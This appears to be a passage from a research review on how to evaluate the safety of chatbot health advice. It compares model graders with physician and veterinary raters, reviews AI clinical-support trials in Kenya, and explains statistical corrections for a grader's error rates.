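Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found harm by omission in 551 answers, but Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler rubric, gave 477 of those a zero for omission. Gemini would still pass the usual check for agreement with clinicians. When two physicians graded 100 answers with the same rubric as Gemini, their weighted kappas with it were 0.571 and 0.745, compared with 0.578 between the two physicians. Gringras attributes Gemini's low scores to the rubric, under which a refusal can't score above 1 for omission if it refers the person to usable help. A better grader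 or a more careful physician would reach the same result by following that rubric.

The detailed protocol isn't necessarily right, though. Opus graded its own answers along with those of other models, and one physician wrote all the scenarios and reference answers. A physician who thinks nobody should taper a sedative alone would agree with Gemini, and ten days is too short for a safe taper according to the reference answer.

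### Whether wording sways raters

The Edinburgh survey by Griot and Ward, which compared ChatGPT's answers to pet owners with a vet's, is the closest veterinary evidence on wording. The questions came from a Reddit forum, and the vet had 25 years' experience and didn't know the purpose of the study. ChatGPT and the vet both had to write 150 to 250 words. The participants gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

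| | ChatGPT | Veterinarian |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Quality of the information | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| Empathy | 4.53 | 3.35 |

ChatGPT's answers had a short introduction and conclusion and more sympathetic language, while the vet's were more factual and direct. This style may also have raised ChatGPT's quality scores and led more participants to trust its answers, and *PetQA*'s gap between helpfulness and factual scores suggests a similar effect on model graders. But the Edinburgh answers differed in content as well as style, so ChatGPT's advice may have been better.

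Griot and Ward suggest that vets and veterinary students may have rated ChatGPT more harshly than the public did because they noticed its less precise terminology. The two groups' empathy ratings didn't differ significantly. Griot and Ward also cite a study in which veterinary educators found students' discharge handouts for dogs with neurological conditions more empathetic than ChatGPT's.

Hiding the author's name may not be enough to blind the raters. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about medicines, three evaluators recognised 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 chatbot answers. They may have recognised them by length, since the median answer was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians. Griot and Ward's word limit removes that clue, but not the sympathetic opening.

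Clinicians can be more critical when they have to send a message themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that raters often judged them at least as good as clinicians' replies. But in real pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one such pilot, in which examples showed physicians keeping a draft's pleasantries but changing its substance.

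### How many errors raters catch

Physicians miss serious errors in drafts they are about to send. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each one, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the problem adequately, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The physicians came from 13 clinics, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty physicians and four errors are too few for a precise detection rate.

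Model graders may notice fewer clinical errors than physicians do, and more communication errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians and two versions of a model grader checked the same 100 AI-drafted messages. The physicians reported 54 errors of clinical reasoning and 16 of communication. The basic grader reported 43 clinical and 37 communication errors, and the improved grader reported 36 and 32. The drafts had no answer key, so some of the extra clinical errors the physicians reported could be false alarms.

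Researchers can create an answer key by planting the errors themselves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with eight types of error and measured how well model graders separated each faulty version from the correct one, where 0 means not at all. The graders scored 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused clinical evidence. The researchers had expected missing steps to be easier. Misreported clinical values had the lowest score, so some wrong numbers were also hard to find.

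Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found an even larger gap in notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and tested eight grader designs, all with access to the transcript. The graders scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and having graders vote didn't usefully improve the results.

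Fox and colleagues propose that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to check. They therefore had the grader list every fact in the transcript and look for each one in the note. One version of this method found 36.9% of the flawed notes with 6.2% false alarms, and another found 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms. Both versions did better than chance but still missed most omissions.

The method would also be harder to use in the cat's case, because there is no transcript from which a grader could copy a possible blockage onto its list.

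Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, apparently the one above, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught few of either. Physicians also connected facts better than models did in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025). They flagged notes whose treatment didn't fit the earlier findings, while the models, which are now old, often passed them.

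### A planted-error test, step by step

None of these experiments separates the effect of a clinical error from the effect of good writing. A planted-error test can do that by varying both:

1. Write a safe reply and have specialists check it. This step matters, because Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes by clinicians and found that every one differed materially from its own transcript.
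2. Change one clinical point to make an unsafe version. For the cat, "take him to a vet now" becomes "see a vet if he's no better in two days". For the dog, 2 mg becomes 20 mg.
3. Write both versions in polished and in plain wording of about the same length, and have another vet confirm that the medical content is identical.
4. Show each rater only one of the four versions, mixed in with other replies. Don't reveal who wrote them or how many contain errors.
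5. Ask whether the reply is safe and, if not, what is wrong with it. A vet who flags the reply about the cat because of its diet advice hasn't found the error.

A polished unsafe reply could read, "I'm sorry he's so uncomfortable. Offer him plenty of fresh water, and see a vet if he's no better in two days." A plain one could read, "Could be his bladder. Give him lots of water. If he is not better in 2 days go to a vet."

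Suppose 200 vets take part, so that 50 see each version. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that everyone who flags an unsafe reply names the right error:

| Vets who flag the reply, out of 50 | Unsafe, polished | Unsafe, plain | Safe, polished | Safe, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cat | 20 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Tenfold dose | 42 | 46 | 3 | 5 |

These counts give the vets' sensitivity (unsafe replies flagged) and specificity (safe replies passed):

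- Cat: sensitivity = (20 + 30) / 100 = 50%, specificity = (48 + 42) / 100 = 90%
- Dose: sensitivity = (42 + 46) / 100 = 88%, specificity = (47 + 45) / 100 = 92%

The clinical change from safe to unsafe replies raised the flag rate by 40 percentage points for the cat (from 10% to 50%) and by 80 for the dose (from 8% to 88%). Changing the wording from polished to plain raised it by 16 points for the cat (from 22% to 38%) and by 6 for the dose (from 45% to 51%).

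In this example, the vets respond more to the medical content than to the style, but style matters a lot when the error is an omission. They catch 60% of the unsafe cat replies in plain wording and only 40% in polished wording. Since chatbots write polished text, a company should use the 40% figure.

Polished wording mainly makes the vets more lenient about all replies, and only slightly worse at telling unsafe ones from safe ones. In the table, the gap between the flag rates for unsafe and safe cat replies is 40 − 4 = 36 points with polished wording and 60 − 16 = 44 points with plain wording. A company could partly correct for the leniency by asking the vets to flag a reply at a lower level of suspicion.

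Even with 200 vets, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of wording runs from about 5 to 27 points for the cat question and from −2 to 14 for the dose question, so the second result is compatible with no effect. With only two questions, we also can't infer much about other errors. A proper test would need dozens of questions. It should also report sensitivity separately for each type of error, because here the average over both replies is 69% even though half the vets passed the reply that could kill the cat.

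The same test is easier to run on model graders, because one grader can rate all four versions in separate calls. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) recommends counting a pair as correct only if the model flags the faulty version and passes the correct one. A grader that flags everything has 100% sensitivity and judges half the texts correctly, but it gets no pair right. The paper tested 15 models on data in three languages and found that they could locate the relevant passage and still give both versions the same verdict. The same model could lean towards "error" in one language and "no error" in another.

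### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If a fluent reply about a dog contains an absurd dose, a rater who doesn't know the right dose may still notice that something is out of place.

Fox and colleagues' work partly supports the objection. They tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, and 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Facts recur in real notes, so a test made up only of clean omissions isn't representative. None of the cut-offs the team had set using planted errors worked on notes from commercial products.

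However, the bias can go in either direction. Their graders did worst when a second mention of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note, which suggests that tests that remove every mention are too easy. A clumsy edit to a safe reply could also make graders suspect a correct sentence, which would make specificity look worse than it is.

The remedy is to use errors from practice. The 28 dangerous chatbot answers in Cai and colleagues' urology study would be a good start, since no researcher invented them for a test. A specialist could correct only the dangerous part of each answer to make a safe version for comparison. For drug errors in animals, the incident reports in Wallis and colleagues' study show which errors to plant. Drug errors were the most common type in all three hospitals, and 58% of them were wrong doses.

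Collections of reported errors are biased because they include only errors that somebody noticed. Wallis and colleagues say that voluntary reporting underestimates how often errors occur, and errors plausible enough to fool everyone are probably the least likely to be reported. Emergency clinics could find some of these by asking owners of cats with urinary blockages whether they had consulted a chatbot, and keeping a copy of its advice.

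## Whether safety ratings predict what happens to patients

A reply can harm the blocked cat only if his owner reads it, takes it as permission to wait, and actually waits, and the blockage then lasts long enough to injure the cat. A rater who sees only the text can judge what it recommends but has to guess whether the other steps would follow.

Suppose 100 owners of blocked cats get the reply that recommends waiting two days. Sixty of them wait, but 40 would have waited anyway, so the reply caused 20 delays. If a quarter of those delays kill a cat that prompt treatment would have saved, the reply caused five deaths. A rater who gave the reply the worst safety score would be right, even though it did not affect whether the other 95 cats survived.

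Good advice also helps a patient only if someone reads it and can act on it. "Take him to a vet now" doesn't help a cat whose owner stops reading before that sentence or can't pay the bill.

To test whether safety ratings predict harm, researchers would follow patients who got advice rated safe or unsafe and compare the two groups' outcomes. The closest studies are from human medicine, and three of them took place in the same group of clinics in Kenya.

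### Advice, action and follow-up in Kenya

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records, a button that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked the system for advice. The physicians saw the clinician's first notes, the advice and the final notes, so they could judge whether the advice was safe and whether the clinician had acted on it.

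| What the reviewers found | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Advice that fully or mostly followed local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| An actively harmful recommendation in the advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| A harmful recommendation that appeared, fully or partly, in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| A risk in the first notes that the advice helped to remove or reduce | 118 | 8.0% |
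| A risky plan that the clinician kept despite helpful advice | 362 | 25% |

Fourteen pieces of advice failed the guideline question, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful pieces passed it. A company that published only the 99% figure would have left most of the harmful advice unreported.

Penda's own quality team searched patients' follow-up records and the clinics' incident reports for the 115 cases in which the advice was rated harmful, and found no patient it had harmed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' ratings were wrong. A patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in Penda's records. Even if the search had caught every injury, finding none in 67 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

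The study also had no comparison group. The reviewers had found severe or life-threatening risks in 137 of the clinicians' first notes, but the paper reports no similar search for injuries among those patients. Finding several injuries among them and none among the 67 would suggest that the search worked and that the harmful advice was less dangerous than it looked. If neither group had any recorded injuries, the search may have been poor at finding harm.

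Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only about 22% of the beneficial advice. The team reviewed the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians adopt that kind of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually means changing it. The higher uptake of harmful advice may therefore not mean that it is more persuasive.

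Reviewer agreement is a weak point. Most records had one reviewer, and a second physician independently rated a random 10%. The agreement statistics appear only in a supplementary table. No one reviewed more than 120 records, about 8% of the total, yet one reviewer reported 10 of the 37 major concerns (27%). All the reviewers had passed a calibration exercise beforehand, but they could pass it with up to half of their answers one step off the reference answer.

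### Better ratings without better outcomes

Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically during every visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Two studies compared clinicians who had this version with colleagues who didn't, and measured both ratings and patient outcomes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, paid for the study and helped analyse it. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could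 easily be chance (p = 0.23), and more than 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

The second study was a randomised trial with much better follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, funded by the Gates Foundation, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients, phoned them after 3 and 14 days, and lost only 90 to follow-up. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated the tool group's work higher. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in the tool group as in the control group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group.

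After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw percentages point in the opposite direction, probably because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

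In both studies the ratings improved, but the patients did about equally well. One possible reason is that the raters were partly grading how well the treatment was documented. A fuller note makes the same treatment look better justified, and by the end of Korom and colleagues' study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the tool group and 490 in the other.

The physicians in that study agreed poorly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Random mistakes by blinded raters make two groups look more alike, so they don't explain the improvement. A shared preference for longer notes could explain some of it, because it would raise one group's ratings more than the other's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded the visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. It may have made fewer random mistakes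 than the physicians, or it may have been biased towards notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape.

A second reason is that most errors in primary care don't change how the patient feels a week later. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet about 96% of the patients reached by phone were feeling better. If a treatment error doubled a patient's chance of not recovering, cutting errors from 57% to 49% would lower the share of patients who weren't better only from 4.3% to 4.1%. Neither study could have detected a difference that small, so the ratings could be quite valid even if outcomes looked the same with and without the tool.

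A third is that clinicians often didn't do what the tool advised. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Among patients with fever, correct antibiotic use was no more common with the tool (42%) than without it (46%), although these groups were small.

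Advice that would be rated safe doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as one death in Korom and colleagues' study shows. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the breathing. Any physician would have rated that advice safe, but the infant died. It's unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they didn't display reliably early in the rollout.

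Korom and colleagues also made one direct comparison between ratings and what patients did next, and found the opposite of what one would expect. Of patients who had received medication that a physician rated inappropriate, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. The researchers attribute this to patients feeling looked after when they get the drugs they expected. They ran this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that not seeking care elsewhere is a poor sign that the advice was safe. Pet owners who are given unnecessary antibiotics for their animals may be just as satisfied.

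### When the user has to understand the advice

Most pet owners can't recognise bad advice or fill gaps in good advice as a clinical officer can, so a study of laypeople is more relevant to them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

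Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Performance fell at each step between the model and the person:

| Step | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario and answers alone | 94.9% on average |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
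| The participant names one in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from participants' opening messages, which left out important information in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The second drop came when participants didn't pick out the correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct.

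The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, an error that can kill a cat with a blocked urethra.

The usual tests predicted the participants' results poorly. Bean and colleagues found almost no correlation between those results and the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with the real users' results.

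The chatbots in this study are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and an owner watching his own cat strain may read more carefully, or may panic and read less. No one rated the safety of each reply, so the study shows that correct answers don't lead to good decisions, which is slightly different from showing that high safety ratings don't. But most ratings are of replies to a complete written question, as in the first row of the table. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and a rater who saw only the first conversation would have given it full marks.

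### Judging harm from records

Even when researchers follow patients up, someone still has to judge whether the advice caused the outcome. Research on hospital deaths shows that this is hard to judge.

In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 trained internists review 111 deaths at hospitals for US military veterans. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with the best care, and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. But they often disagreed about which deaths were preventable, with a reliability of only 0.34 for two reviewers. After correcting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

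Disagreement between reviewers inflates the count when events are rare and a single reviewer's opinion is enough to count one. If 20 reviewers each read the records of the same 100 deaths and call five preventable, but no two reviewers choose the same death, each reports a rate of 5% even though 19 of the 20 reviewers think each death was not preventable. The Kenyan safety review could have the same problem, since it relied mostly on single reviewers and its later audit found that many of the major concerns were judgement calls rather than clear errors.

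Later work hasn't solved this. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that published estimates of the share of hospital deaths that are preventable range from 6% to 27%. A finer scale doesn't seem to help. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared a five-point scale with one from 0 to 100 and found low reliability on both. When the UK government planned to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year, *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) argued that the method was unsuitable, partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable.

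Knowing the outcome can also sway a reviewer. The experts in *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit* knew that every patient had died, which may have made them more likely to see errors. They agreed strongly with each other, but the paper acknowledges that both could have been biased in the same way. A vet who knows that the cat died will probably judge the advice to wait two days more harshly than a vet who knows that the cat passed a normal amount of urine an hour later.

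Randomisation avoids much of this difficulty. If chance decides which owners get which version of a chatbot, researchers can compare the number of deaths in each group without deciding why any particular cat died. The Kenyan trial only partly achieved this, because its definition of treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths and return visits. Two physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled disagreements they couldn't resolve. Blinding protects against favouritism towards the tool, but the outcome still depended partly on the physicians' ratings.

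### Designing a veterinary outcome study

None of the veterinary studies of AI advice above followed the animals afterwards. A study that did would have to join several sources of data, because each one misses some animals:

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot logs | The owner's exact words, the reply and the time | Whether the owner did anything |
| Clinic records | Time of arrival, diagnosis, treatment and survival | Animals that went elsewhere or never came in |
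| Poison-centre and incident reports | Wrong doses and toxic products that owners actually gave | Cases nobody noticed or reported |
| Calls to owners | Animals that recovered or died at home | Owners who don't answer |

The first step is to link each conversation to an animal. When owners open the chat, they could consent and enter a phone number or the animal's microchip number, which the clinic also records. This would be easiest for a service owned by a group of clinics, which could use its own records as Penda did. But its users would probably already have a vet, and such owners may act faster than others.

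Time to presentation is the delay between the owner's first message and the cat's arrival at a clinic. The log and the clinic's computer record both times automatically, without anyone's judgment. The study should also ask when the straining began, because an owner who writes on the second day has less time left than one who writes in the first hour. At the clinic, the vet could record whether the cat was blocked and measure his blood potassium, which rises to dangerous levels when a blockage lasts. Both findings would be a firmer check on the raters' verdicts than another opinion.

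The animals that never arrive are the hardest to count and probably the most important. In this invented example, 300 owners of straining male cats use a chatbot:

- Clinic records show 210 of the cats, of which 12 died.
- Calls reach the owners of 60 others, of which 6 died at home.
- The last 30 owners never answer.

From the clinic records alone, the death rate is 12/210, or 5.7%. With the calls, it is 18/270, or 6.7%. The true rate for all 300 cats could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, depending on how many of the 30 missing cats died. Follow-up can vary widely even within the same clinics, as the two Kenyan studies show. Korom and colleagues relied on routine calls and reached fewer than 40% of patients. The trial asked patients for consent to follow-up before the visit and kept calling them, and it lost about 1%.

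The study should count euthanasia separately from other deaths and record the reason, because a patient can die even when the advice worked. For example, an owner might bring his cat in within an hour because the chatbot told him to, then have it put down because he can't afford the treatment.

Researchers could randomise owners between the existing chatbot and a version with an extra rule for urgent cases. Because they can't ethically give owners advice they believe to be dangerous, both versions would have to meet the current standard, and someone would have to monitor the results. Raters would score the replies from both versions before anyone knew the outcomes. If owners using the version with better safety ratings also brought in cats with urinary blockages sooner, that would be evidence that the ratings predict what happens to patients.

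An easier first step is what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the tool's output is stored but not shown. A veterinary phone line could let a chatbot draft replies to real calls while nurses continue to give the advice. The clinic's diagnosis would later show which callers had a blocked cat, and researchers could check how many of the drafts that told those callers to wait had been judged safe by raters. Owners wouldn't see the drafts, so the study couldn't show how they would have acted on them, but the drafts also couldn't harm their animals.

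### Whether to measure something earlier than death

Many researchers would object that patient outcomes are a poor test of ratings because serious harm is too rare and has too many other causes. The Kenyan trial supports the point about rarity, since it recorded only 33 hospitalisations and deaths in total. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. They also warn that finding no difference between the groups doesn't show that the tool is as safe as usual care.

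Confounding is an equally serious problem outside randomised trials. Owners who consult a chatbot may be younger, poorer or further from a clinic than those who phone a vet, and any of these differences could affect whether the cat survives. Owners may also use a chatbot mainly when the signs seem mild, which would make its advice look safer than it is.

The usual solution is to measure something that happens earlier and more often, such as a late arrival at the clinic or a wrong dose. Epocrates, reporting on the trial, suggests that future trials may need composite or process measures. The choice of process measure matters, because the Kenyan results showed better notes and better-rated treatment plans without any clear effect on patients. Those two measures are judgements of a text, whereas the time at which a cat reached the clinic or the number of tablets a dog swallowed is a fact about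 what happened to the animal.

An intermediate measure is also useful only if it tracks something that leads to harm. Arrival time is a good substitute for the outcome in a cat with a blocked urethra, because a day's delay can be fatal, but not in a dog with a mild itch, where a day's delay doesn't matter. The study would therefore need different measures for different conditions. As with triage scores, it should include unnecessary visits as well as late ones.

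The objection is also weaker for emergencies than for primary care as a whole. Most of Penda's patients had infections and other common complaints, and about 2% of treatments failed, whereas nearly 30% of the blocked cats in Beeston and colleagues' study died. A study limited to straining male cats, collapsed dogs and suspected poisonings would record far more deaths per thousand animals than one covering every question owners ask. Its results would be of little use for judging advice on diet or fleas, but ratings most need checking in cases where a wrong "safe" rating can kill.

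A study could then use late arrivals and wrong doses as its main measures and also count deaths. If raters' verdicts of "unsafe" predicted neither late arrivals nor wrong doses, there would be little reason to expect them to predict deaths. If they did predict late arrivals, vets could use what they already know about the disease to link those delays to deaths, and they know a good deal about a blocked urethra.

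## Combining expert review and model grading in one evaluation

A company with 10,000 chatbot replies to pet owners can't pay veterinarians to read them all, and it can't rely on a model grader's count of the unsafe ones without checking it. The company can have vets rate a few hundred replies, use those ratings to measure the grader's errors, and correct its count. The pet examples in this section are invented. The studies come from human medicine or outside medicine, and nobody seems to have published a veterinary evaluation that makes this correction.

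### The order of the work

1. Pilot the rubric. A few vets rate about 30 replies, compare notes and rewrite any criterion that they read differently. These replies don't count towards the results.
2. Have at least two vets rate each reply in the expert sample independently.
3. Measure their agreement on each criterion before they discuss anything.
4. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original verdicts.
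5. Compare the model grader with the settled verdicts, again criterion by criterion.
6. Let the grader rate the remaining replies, and correct its totals.
7. Repeat the check when the grader or the chatbot changes.

Agreement has to be measured before the vets discuss a case, because two vets who have talked it through will usually give the same verdict. The vets also shouldn't see the grader's verdict, so that their judgments stay independent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, displayed the grader's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards it. This makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

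Raw ratings can also expose a careless reviewer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), three physicians reviewed chatbots' answers to medical questions. One of them labelled 87.8% of the answers in one batch of 90 unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another batch, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. Afrasyab excluded that batch of ratings. The problem might have gone unnoticed if the physicians had discussed the answers before rating them.

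For the fifth step, the team needs replies that it didn't use to improve the grader's instructions, because a grader can improve on the cases used for tuning without improving on new ones. When Bokov and colleagues tuned a grader, its average error on safety fell from 0.78 to 0.73 points on the tuning cases, but it got no better at rating safety on new cases.

The team should also decide beforehand how many mistakes it will accept from the model on each criterion. The model may do well on "tells the owner to go to a vet immediately" and badly on "contains anything else that could injure the cat". The vets then have to keep rating the second criterion themselves, and the company can report results for it only for the replies they read or as an estimate from that sample.

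### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose the grader flags 600 of the 10,000 replies, or 6%. The expert sample shows that it catches 60% of unsafe replies (sensitivity 0.60) and passes 97% of safe ones (specificity 0.97). Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so if U is the true share of unsafe replies,

flagged share = sensitivity × U + (1 − specificity) × (1 − U)

Solving for U gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders:

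U = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.57, or about 5.3%.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 316 | 284 | 600 |
| Passed | 210 | 9,190 | 9,400 |
| Total | 526 | 9,474 | 10,000 |

Nearly half of the flags were wrong, and two in five unsafe replies were not flagged. The raw rate of 6% was close to the true rate only because the 284 false flags and the 210 missed replies nearly cancelled out.

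The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the sensitivity of 0.60 came from only 20 unsafe replies, of which the grader found 12, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.39 to 0.78. Across that interval, the estimate of U falls from about 8% to about 4%.

Specificity can matter even more, although safe replies are much easier to find. If the grader passed 291 of 300 safe replies, the interval for its specificity is about 0.944 to 0.984. Across that narrow range, the estimate of U goes from 0.7% to 7.6%, because a small change in the false-alarm rate applies to more than 9,000 safe replies. With both sources of uncertainty included, Lee and colleagues' interval for U is roughly 1% to 9%.

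In this case, the vets would have got a more precise estimate without the grader. If they had rated 320 replies chosen at random and counted the unsafe ones, the margin of error would have been about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected grader improves on an expert-only estimate most easily when about half of the answers are correct and the grader is very accurate. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a set of general conversations rated by users, and none was accurate enough, though one was on an easier test. Unsafe advice is usually rare and hard to grade, so adding 10,000 model grades may not make a company's safety estimate more precise. The grader is still useful for finding 316 of the dangerous replies.

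The formula can give a negative rate. On 120 answers in Afrasyab's study, the grader, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 44% as unsafe, while the majority of the clinicians called only 6.7% unsafe. In a separate sample, the grader flagged all six unsafe answers, a sensitivity of 1.00, but its specificity was only 0.55, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.67. With these values, the formula gives −2%, while a specificity of 0.67 gives 16%. The two samples contained different mixtures of answers, which may explain part of the mismatch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. Zero is a possible rate, but a company that reports it should explain that the correction failed, or readers will think that the company found no unsafe replies.

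### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of expert labels with a much larger set of model predictions. For the unsafe rate, the formula is

estimate = grader's rate in all replies + (experts' rate in the sample − grader's rate in the sample)

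Suppose the grader flags 6.0% of all 10,000 replies. The vets rate a random 500 and find 26 unsafe (5.2%), while the grader flags 32 of the same 500 (6.4%). The grader's rate in the sample is 1.2 points higher than the vets' rate, so the estimate for all 10,000 replies is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8%.

This works even with a bad grader, but a bad grader adds noise. If the vets and the grader both flagged 16 of the 500 replies, the margin of error is about 2.05 points, slightly worse than the 1.95 from the vets' ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, deals with this by giving the grader a weight, w:

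estimate = experts' rate in the sample + w × (grader's rate in all replies − grader's rate in the sample)

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it does not use the grader. The method sets w from the data. Here w is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 5.0% with a margin of about 1.7 points. To get a similar margin alone, the vets would have had to read about 700 replies instead of 500. A much better grader that caught 95% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe ones would cut the margin to about 0.9 points, even with the original formula.

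Both versions assume that the expert sample is representative of all the replies. If the 500 replies in the sample came from a weekday afternoon and the 10,000 include nights and weekends, when more owners write about emergencies, the grader's error in the sample may not match its error overall. The Rogan-Gladen formula is less affected by this because it allows the share of unsafe replies to differ between the two sets. But it still assumes that the grader catches the same proportion of unsafe replies and passes the same proportion of safe ones in both. That could also be false if the grader makes more mistakes on night-time emergencies.

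### Which replies the vets should read

A random sample contains few unsafe replies. At a rate of 5.3%, the vets would have to read about 1,900 replies to find 100 unsafe ones. Even then, a sensitivity estimate of 0.60 would have a margin of error running from about 0.50 to 0.69. It makes sense to oversample replies that are more likely to be unsafe, such as flagged replies or replies about emergencies.

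The team then has to reweight the results. Suppose the vets read 300 of the 600 flagged replies and 300 of the 9,400 that the grader passed, choosing at random within each group:

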